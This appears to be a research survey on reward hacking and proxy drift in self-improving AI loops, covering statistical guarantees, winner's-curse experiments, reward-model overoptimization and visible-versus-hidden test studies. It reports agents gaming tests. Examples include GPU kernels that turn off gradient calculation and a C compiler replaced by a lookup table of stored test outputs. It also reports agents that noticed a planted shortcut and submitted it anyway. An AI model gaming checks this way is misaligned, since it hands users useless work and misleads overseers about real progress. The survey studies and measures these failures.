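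Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a similar result for AI agents. They assume five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, and prove that any optimized agent puts too little effort into the aspects left out. The agent could still improve in every aspect while dividing its effort badly. They also prove that the evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as an agent gets more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than the evaluation budget. They conjecture, with partial analysis, that agents above some level of capability start to degrade the evaluation itself.

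### Guarantees that last a whole run

Statistical guarantees can survive repeated updates if the score stays fixed. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give every attempt to install a change its own allowance for error, chosen before the test begins. The allowances for all attempts together add up to no more than a chosen total $\delta$. One suitable allowance for attempt $k$ is

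$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

If $\delta$ is 5 percent, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5 percent chance of error and the tenth about 0.045 percent. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5 percent, however long the loop runs. There is therefore at least a 95 percent chance that the system's expected score never falls.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 51,000 fresh tasks give a true 2-point gain an 80 percent chance of acceptance on the first attempt. By the hundredth attempt, the same chance requires about 113,000. For a 10-point gain, the figures are about 2,000 and 4,500. Other tests may need fewer tasks, but any of them needs many to confirm a small improvement. Wu and colleagues also simulated loops that skipped confirmation and accepted any change to a numerical integration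 program that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In one setting, 76.5 percent of these 40-round runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change.

Every update in the ten-task example would qualify for this guarantee, because each one actually raises the timed success rate by 10 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the score the designer declared, which here is the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also assume that no candidate can alter the grader, the gate or the confirmation data.

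Other guarantees also cover only the chosen score. *GUARD* (2026) describes a loop that edits an agent's harness and proves that the measured self-review score never falls, because the loop accepts only changes that raise it. The proof does not cover accuracy on held-out tasks, which is left to experiments. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits the expected share of inferior changes among those accepted. Allowing occasional mistakes can let more good changes through, but changes are still judged inferior by the chosen score.

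A loop may also change how flexibly the system learns. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a system that modifies itself keeps the guarantee that its learning will carry over to new data, whatever the data look like, only if there is a fixed cap on the capacity of the models it can become. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. Without a cap, the system could change itself until it fits any data it is given, and a good fit would no longer predict performance on new cases. This too is a worst-case result, and a flexible system may still learn well from the data it actually encounters.

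### How quickly the score could stop helping

None of these theorems gives a speed. A simpler model of loops that adjust a system's weights in small steps includes a speed only as an assumption.

Let $F$ be true performance and $g$ its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises $F$ fastest. The loop cannot observe $g$, so it follows an internal score instead. Its update is $\eta(\rho g + \text{noise})$, where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\rho$ is the alignment between the internal score and true performance. At $\rho = 1$ the update includes the whole true gradient, at 0 it includes none, and below 0 it points the wrong way. The noise comes partly from the random samples that the system generates, with variance $\sigma_G^2$, and partly from grading errors, with variance $\sigma_V^2$. If $L$ bounds how sharply $F$ curves, true performance rises on average whenever

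$$\rho\,\|g\|^2 > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2\right).$$

The left side is progress in the right direction, and the right side is the harm from overshooting and random movement. With a gradient of length 1, $L = 1$, a step size of 0.1 and a total noise variance of 4, alignment must be above about 0.2. Doubling the step size raises this threshold to about 0.4. Halving the gradient's length at the original step size raises it to about 0.8. A score that was good enough early in a run, when large gains were available, can therefore become inadequate later even if its alignment stays the same.

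The model then assumes that alignment does change. If $\theta$ stands for the weights,

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\gamma\left\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\|,$$

so each unit of distance that the weights travel costs $\gamma$ of alignment. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, a loop that has moved its weights 3 units has lost 0.3. When alignment is low, the condition for continued gains is approximately

$$\rho > \frac{\eta L(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2)}{2\|g\|^2}.$$

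To stay above this level, engineers would have to restore alignment from time to time, with new human data or a stronger grader. Averaging several graders with independent errors reduces $\sigma_V^2$ and so lowers the requirement, but it does not slow the decay.

The inequality for a single step can be proved with calculus if the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the gradient, and if there is no steady push in a wrong direction. These are strong assumptions for a model that grades its own work, since the same blind spot can affect both the answer and the grade. The inequality is a sufficient condition for improvement, so a loop that doesn't satisfy it may still improve.

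The decay rule is an unproven, heuristic version of Goodhart's law. It assigns the same penalty to a real improvement as to an exploit if both move the weights equally far. In some settings the rule is wrong. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself is scored by the rules of the game, so its score stays accurate however many games it plays. Where the score is only a proxy for true performance, $\gamma$ could be large or close to zero, and estimating it requires measuring true performance as the loop runs.

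## Experiments on lucky winners in small evaluation sets

Measuring how far a real loop's score drifts from true performance requires running the loop and checking its results on a large hidden test. Hu and Tang did this for a simple loop in which a language model rewrites its own instruction while its weights stay fixed. The questions have fixed answers and the model cannot alter the grader, so any gap between the score and true performance comes mainly from luck.

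### Rewriting one instruction for twenty rounds

Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the same model proposed rewrites and solved the problems. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each run started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of roughly 20 rounds, the model wrote four rewrites, and the simplest gate chose among them using the same selection questions throughout the run.

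In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, at least on TREC, where 75 to 100 percent of first-round candidates beat the one-sentence start. In later rounds, only 4 to 39 percent of candidates beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average candidate lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A proposer with 14 billion parameters did little better. After the first round, therefore, the gate mainly has to reject bad changes. It does this badly with 16 selection questions, because one lucky answer adds more than 6 points to a candidate's score.

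### How far the winner's score overstates its gain

Statisticians call the shortfall of a selected winner the winner's curse. Hu and Tang's model splits the error in a candidate's measured gain into two parts. One part is the candidate's own. All four candidates share the other part, $c$, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same questions. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and $e$ that of their individual errors. Measured gains within a round then have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, and the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true gain by an average of

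$$\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\sigma\,\kappa_K + E[c].$$

The bracket is the share of the variation among candidates that comes from luck. The factor $\kappa_K$ is how many standard deviations the best of $K$ normal draws lies above the average. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The shared error averages zero if the questions are fresh.

Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and individual errors have one of 4. Measured gains then have a standard deviation of 5 points, luck accounts for 64 percent of their variance, and the winner's gain is overstated by an average of $0.64 \times 5 \times 1.03 = 3.3$ points. Using sixteen times as many questions would reduce the standard deviation of the individual errors to 1 point and the average overstatement to 0.3 points.

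The formula covers the best candidate whether or not the gate accepts it. Accepted candidates overstate their gains by more when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful candidate needs luck to pass. Hu and Tang also simulated this case and compared the results with real first-round acceptances. With 16 questions, the simulation predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the average in the real loops was 9.1. The match is much looser within a single task. On Banking77, the simulation predicted 7.0 points, and the real overstatement was 12.9.

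In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated how much a loop appears to improve when none of its proposals changes anything. If the scores are independent random draws, the $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$. A loop that tries 99 useless proposals one after another will therefore accept about 4.2 of them on average. Its reported gain will average about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, or 12.5 points if the standard deviation is 5 points. Real candidates answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so an actual loop may report a smaller gain.

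### Losing ground while every change looks like a gain

The harmful case mentioned at the start of this report is Hu and Tang's third proposition. Suppose every proposal costs 1 point of true performance, each measured gain carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and every round draws fresh questions. A candidate looks better than the incumbent if its noise exceeds 1 point, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that the best of four looks better is

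$$1 - \Phi(1)^4 = 1 - 0.841^4 \approx 0.50,$$

where $\Phi(1)$ is the chance that a normal draw falls less than one standard deviation above its mean. The gate accepts a change about every second round, so true performance falls by about half a point a round. Each accepted change reports a gain, about 0.6 points on average. After twenty rounds the log shows roughly ten improvements that add up to 6 points, and the system is 10 points worse.

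Testing more candidates per round speeds up the loss, while using more questions slows it. With sixteen candidates a round, the gate accepts a harmful change 94 percent of the time. With four candidates and four times as many questions, it does so 9 percent of the time.

Real candidates differ in quality, but single decisions still show a loss close to this one. Hu and Tang replayed decisions from the exploratory runs, drawing 16 new questions for each, and the simplest gate's decisions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average. But the replay covers one decision at a time, and whole runs on a fixed set of questions turned out differently.

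### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting a second, larger experiment, with eight runs for each combination of task, gate and selection-set size. They also took the proposer's failure examples from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set improved only the measurement. The table shows the averages for the simplest gate, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
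|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell steeply with the larger set on every task, although the drop on Banking77 just missed statistical significance. Real gains grew on TREC, but the larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations. On GSM8K, the 1.6-point difference was smaller than its standard error, and the larger set mostly made the reported gain, which was small, more accurate.

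The apparent decline on Banking77 in the exploratory runs did not replicate. Three exploratory runs with 16 questions had lost an average of 5.4 points, but the eight new runs lost an average of only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and half of them lost nothing. The new runs' selection scores still rose by 12.5 points.

Stricter gates did not help over whole runs. With 16 questions, a gate that chose a winner on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below the simplest gate. A gate that discounted measured gains using data from earlier runs finished 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. A conventional significance test rarely accepted anything with so few questions, and on TREC it missed 7 to 12 points of real gain. The discounting gate had avoided the average loss in the single-decision replay, so reusing the questions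 must change the problem somehow.

### Lock-in

A lucky incumbent may keep out better candidates, because they have to beat its inflated score on the same questions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 50 percent scores 65 percent on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 55 percent and average luck scores 55 percent, and the gate rejects it.

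The runs fit this idea. With 16 questions, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting version's in the first three rounds, and by 13.6 points more after round ten. When a change replaced an incumbent that had itself been selected, the measured gain was 5.2 points too high, about half the overstatement the model predicts for fresh questions. Lock-in would also explain why whole runs did not decline as the third proposition describes, since reusing questions inflates the reported score but also makes the loop less likely to accept further changes.

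It is less clear whether lock-in prevents much real improvement. In the exploratory runs that scored every candidate on the held-out set, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent after round ten. The share that beat it on the held-out set fell only to 16 percent, but nearly all of these late candidates were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about the margin of error, so they may not have been real improvements. Hu and Tang tried drawing new selection questions every round in one setting with three runs, and this did not raise the final gain.

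### Newer models and two prompt optimizers

All of the improvement in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, came from the first rewrite, so Hu and Tang restarted it from an already competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2, both within the margin of error of zero. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

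Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, the prompt optimizer whose 8-point gain disappeared when researchers added new tasks. GEPA chooses which program to return by its score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, it reported 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. The reported gains are based on the score GEPA uses internally, whereas its developers published results on separate test sets.

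Unlike the simple loop, GEPA gained about 19 real points on TREC whether it used 16 questions or 256. Testing a candidate on 16 questions takes fewer answers, so the smaller set allowed more search. At a budget of 2,250 answers, GEPA had collected 91 programs with 16 questions and 9 with 256. A second optimizer, MIPROv2, writes its candidate instructions in advance, so the amount of search stays nearly constant. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. A small selection set therefore always makes the reported score unreliable, but it need not reduce the real gain if the optimizer uses the answers it saves to find better candidates.

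Loops that edit more than an instruction can also make real gains with small selection sets. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit a coding agent's harness and used 50 validation tasks to choose the final version. When the model could try out an edit before submitting it, the chosen harness solved 41.1 percent of 108 separate test tasks, compared with 34.0 percent for the starting harness. Each of their figures comes from a single run of the loop, and they warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy.

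### A search that improved only its own score

In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe a search whose score rose with almost no real improvement. They wanted to make it cheaper to evaluate agents that operate a computer through its screen, by running a new agent on 32 of a benchmark's 107 tasks and estimating its score on all 107. A coding agent used the results of six models to write methods for choosing the 32 tasks and computing the estimate. The researchers scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The coding agent saw only this validation error and revised its method.

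Over 34 methods, the validation error on six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. The benchmark has 107 tasks, but the number of models mattered here, and six is a tiny selection set. One held-out model is also a very small test, so we can't tell from the 0.1-point increase whether the selection did any harm. Still, almost none of the 2.4-point improvement carried over to that model.

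### Checking a loop's report

Hu and Tang tested a correction that needs no extra evaluations: the loop estimates how much of each accepted gain was luck and subtracts it. With 16 selection questions, this removed most of the average overstatement, but with the simplest gate the average error still ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points across combinations of task and model. Hu and Tang got more accurate reports by keeping 64 questions out of the loop and using them once, to score only the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score candidates. Across 151 such runs, the loop's own report overstated the gain by an average of 10.8 points, and the fresh questions removed this bias. The typical error of a single report fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still nearly as large as the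 average real gain of 6.2 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a fuller correction called SIREN, for use after a search has finished. SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a pool of questions that the search never used into two parts. For each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other to measure their weighted average performance. It then averages the results across splits and computes a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the weights. The guarantee holds for a fixed shortlist and smoothly changing weights, and does not cover a rule that simply picks the winner.

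In tests with eleven models on mathematics and law questions, the winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value. For instructions found by random search on the mathematics questions, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default in only 21 of 44 comparisons, while SIREN was correct in 42. However, the reference value assumes SIREN's own weighting, and the weights in these tests were nearly equal. A candidate that scored 10 points higher got only about 11 percent more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. The winner might perform better than that average when deployed, so part of the 1 to 3 point gap may be real ability.

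Many published loops lack a simple check. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and found that only 60 percent tested the result on tasks that played no part in selection. An AI assistant classified most of the studies and seems to have overcounted, since the share was 45 percent in a random sample that people also classified.

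### Apparent changes in an untrained model

Noise can also look like learning when a loop changes the model's weights. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds and tested an untrained copy the same way. They tracked which problems each version could solve. When the untrained copy answered 200 mathematics problems twice, giving one answer per problem each time, it appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these changes came from the way servers process many requests at once, which can alter a model's output even with random sampling switched off. When they drew 128 answers per problem and compared success rates, the copy appeared to learn nothing and forget one problem.

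A popular measure of new ability counts the problems that a model never solved before training and solved at least once afterwards. When the untrained model was compared with a copy of itself, the copy "newly solved" 7 of 25 competition problems in 128 attempts per problem, a rate of 28 percent. Requiring two successes brought the rate to zero in that comparison, but the average over 110 such comparisons was 5.8 percent. One self-training method had scored 4.8 percent, which looked like a small gain only because the noise had been measured once.

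Xu's team then pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem for a statistically reliable rise. The test showed no false gains in the untrained model. Of the 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had rarely or never solved, 8 to 11 improved after training on answers from a stronger model, compared with 0 to 2 after self-training. The test was therefore sensitive enough to detect new ability, and three rounds of self-training produced little of it. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the two approaches did not differ reliably.

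### How often true performance falls

Small selection sets produce false reports of progress far more reliably than they produce decline. In the pre-registered runs with 16 questions and the simplest gate, 19 of the 69 accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy, but the runs on most tasks still ended with a net gain because the early rewrites had helped so much. The clearest average loss with that gate was 2.3 points (standard error 1.1), on Banking77 with the 14-billion-parameter proposer. Losses could build up faster in loops where a bad change also weakens the proposer.

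Training on a model's own answers did more damage. Xu and his colleagues followed 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability. One self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on a sample of them, but in the full set the model lost 106 problems it had been solving. An untrained model would appear to lose about 8. The model had improved overall, but these losses weren't visible in the average.

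The worst decline came from a method that rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On competition problems, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. Late in one run, the majority answer's share rose from 78 to 86 percent and it was correct more often, so the training signal appeared to improve. Over the same step, the share of test answers that exceeded the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent. More training questions would not have exposed this failure, because the model's agreement with itself was not due to chance.

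## Experiments with a visible score and a hidden one

Researchers can let an agent optimize one score and judge the result by another that it never sees. This can catch failures that testing on more questions of the same kind would miss. The hidden score usually takes more computation and is closer to the real goal. For example, the agent might see how fast a piece of code runs alone, while the researchers measure the speed of a whole program that uses it.

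### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022 to measure how far a language model can safely optimize a learned grader. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

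They optimized either by picking the best of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, the researchers tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence and the starting model's reward is zero, the gold reward closely followed

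$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The $\alpha$ term is the gain from moving away from the starting model, and the $\beta$ term is a loss that eventually outgrows it.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 147 samples and the return to zero at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gently. In both cases the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so someone who sees only that score can't tell when to stop.

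Gao's team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it held up in a test with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which delays the fall in gold reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so it had only the effect of stopping early. The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so the experiments could not detect answers that would fool both reward models.

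Later work found the same curve in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. When training let the model move far from its starting point, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. Model size also mattered more than it had in Gao's experiments. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were less prone to the decline than models with 1 billion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a rise and fall in best-of-$n$ accuracy on school mathematics problems, so the pattern does not depend on a second model as the judge.

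Training a new grader between rounds of optimization helps, up to a point. Gao's team calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on a small language model, collecting new comparisons each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds. The most reliable method restarted every round from the original model and trained the grader on all the comparisons so far. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, early damage was hard to undo, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Self-improvement loops may have the same problem, because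 they normally build on the version they kept.

### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, applies the design to loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops agents that run such loops. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task.

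In 43 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, the agent rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone, relative to a standard version. The hidden score was the training speed of a complete neural network that used the kernel. In ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the full set stayed hidden.

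Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step the agent edited the code and ran the visible test, and a tree search chose which versions to develop further. The researchers ran every combination of model, task and configuration three times. They labelled a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. For kernels, this meant that the speedup was above 1.0 when the kernel ran alone but 1.0 or less in training, or that the kernel failed in the full network.

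By this definition, 73.8 percent of the kernel optimizations and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench optimizations were hacks. In the basic configuration, the hack rate for kernels ranged from 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On ALE-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex had the higher rate, at 55.7 percent compared with 33.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but ten problems are too few to rank the models. An edit can speed up a kernel on the visible test but make it useless for training, for instance by turning off gradient calculation or by handling only the data shapes that the test uses.

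On the kernel tasks, the problem grew from 26.4 percent at step 10 of the search to 57.8 percent at step 100. The paper's abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but its main text describes them as the gap between the success rates on the visible and hidden tests. The two are equal only if every real gain also shows up in the visible score, and the paper does not explain why 57.8 is so far below 73.8. On either reading, the figure more than doubled. The increase does not necessarily mean that later steps destroyed real gains, because the figure also rises when a task has no gain on either score at step 10 and only a visible gain at step 100.

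The other four configurations added self-critique, in which the model reviewed the history of edits and scores and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into its later prompts, but the choice of which versions to keep still depended on the visible score. The table gives the hacking rate across all three models, in percent.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
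|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After every new best visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Two schedules cut the kernel rate by 17 and 19 points. But reviewing 15 percent of steps helped while reviewing 10 or 20 percent did not, for no obvious reason, so the benefit may depend on details that would change in another setup. Reviewing every new best score worked best on kernels and worst on ALE-Bench, where it raised the rate by about 21 points. An engineer could not safely use these results to choose a schedule for a new kind of task.

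### Features that work alone but not together

The same team's larger study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), has agents build whole systems from a written specification. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows in separate tests, while a hidden test does both in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Inflation is calculated the same way, but with a different kind of hidden test.

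Over about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the model. Their hidden scores varied widely, and the gap between visible and hidden scores was larger on longer tasks. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code length. In the main text, the figure is 27 points and describes the trend in the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Length was a weak predictor of the gap, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

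Longer tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to their size. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while long tasks averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The trend may therefore reflect sparse testing as much as task length.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had some. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests of combined features had mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, although the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

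One run on the C compiler task shows how a gate can discard real progress. The agent first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later, it used an existing compiler to get the correct output of each visible test program and stored these outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program recognised the test programs and printed the stored outputs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because it had the higher visible score.

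### How much of the gap is cheating

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, Zhao and colleagues found features written as separate pieces that could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. A human programmer could make the same mistake without intending to cheat. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that SpecBench measures differences in test outcomes, not observed tampering or memorized answers.

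Harder hidden tests produce a gap even without gaming. If each feature of a program works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, a test that needs three features passes only 73 percent of the time, which SpecBench would record as a 17-point gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench's visible tests as a target. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, which its own test suite had never checked for. They count this as reward hacking, but I would call it an incomplete test suite. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which also fits an explanation based on ordinary errors, since better programmers make fewer mistakes when they combine features, whereas skill at cheating should grow with ability.

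The kernel measure has a similar weakness. If an operation takes 1 percent of a network's training time, doubling its speed shortens training by half a percent, which ordinary variation between runs can hide. If the hidden measurement then comes out at 1.0 or below, the agent counts as a hacker even though it did what it was asked. On ALE-Bench, the paper equates reward hacking with overfitting the visible cases, which includes lucky gains on small test sets. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall while the proxy rises, so a visible gain with no real change would not count.

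Direct evidence of cheating has to come from the code or the agent's reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares ways of catching agents that store test answers or edit test files. A language model that read the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) looks for intent in agents' written reasoning and in repeated hacking, and reports that an agent that has hacked once almost always hacks again.

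Intent remains hard to judge even with such records. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same devices appeared in the training data and the visible test, so an agent could look up a device's past values instead of learning the general pattern. The hidden test used new devices. Judges labelled 57.1 percent of results as hacking, but they were instructed to include ordinary optimization that had settled on a bad proxy. Most agents showed that they had noticed the shortcut in nearly all of their hacked runs, but they may not have thought it illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 78 percent of such runs and questioned its validity in 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35 percent but still submitted the result. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the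 overall hacking rate by only 6 percentage points.

Whoever pays for the loop gets a useless kernel whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake, so the 73.8 percent figure is still a fair warning about proxy drift. The right remedy depends on the cause. Barriers around the grader would stop an agent from tampering with it, but they would not fix a database whose parts fail to work together.

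### Rewriting the program or the agent

The loops in these two studies by Zhao's team rewrite a program, while the agent doing the rewriting stays the same. A worthless kernel can mislead the rest of its own search, but it does not make the agent a worse programmer, as a bad change to the agent's own code could. A loop that rewrites the agent could also select versions that are good at exploiting visible tests, because those versions would score higher. Neither study tests these possibilities, though *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the kernel test to agents from such a loop.

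The closest evidence in the experiments above comes from Wolf and colleagues, whose models carried damage from one round into the next, but a fixed training algorithm changed those models. A damaged agent that writes its own changes might recover less easily, or it might notice the damage and repair it.

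## Evolutionary searches that met the fitness function but not the task

Engineers were using evolutionary searches long before language models could write code. For decades, these searches have bred programs, circuits and simulated animals by repeatedly copying the candidates that score best. Users have often seen candidates score well without doing the task, although nothing in the early searches could intend to cheat.

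### A search that has only the score to go on

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. A fitness function, which serves as the grader, scores each candidate. The search keeps the high scorers, copies them with random changes called mutations, sometimes combines two parents, and scores the offspring. In work published in 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved walking and swimming creatures made of simulated blocks. He typically used a population of 300, kept the best-scoring fifth in each generation, and gave the higher scorers among them more offspring.

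Mutations are random, and the engineer's goal influences selection only through the fitness function, so a trick that raises the score spreads as readily as a real solution.

A loophole is often easier for an evolutionary search to find than the intended behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from the researchers who saw them. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. The textbook design makes small steering corrections and needs delicately balanced settings. Some of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead, because far more of the possible settings produce spinning. Spinning worked well here, but a search is also more likely to find a loophole when more settings lead to it than to the intended behaviour.

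More attempts also make a search more likely to find a flaw in the simulator. Over 100 generations, Sims's settings produce about 24,000 new creatures. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, the search would have about a 91 percent chance of finding it at least once.

### Cases from before language models

Sims wanted to evolve creatures that could walk or crawl. His fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The trick is obvious in the animation, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating". To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle to the ground before scoring began.

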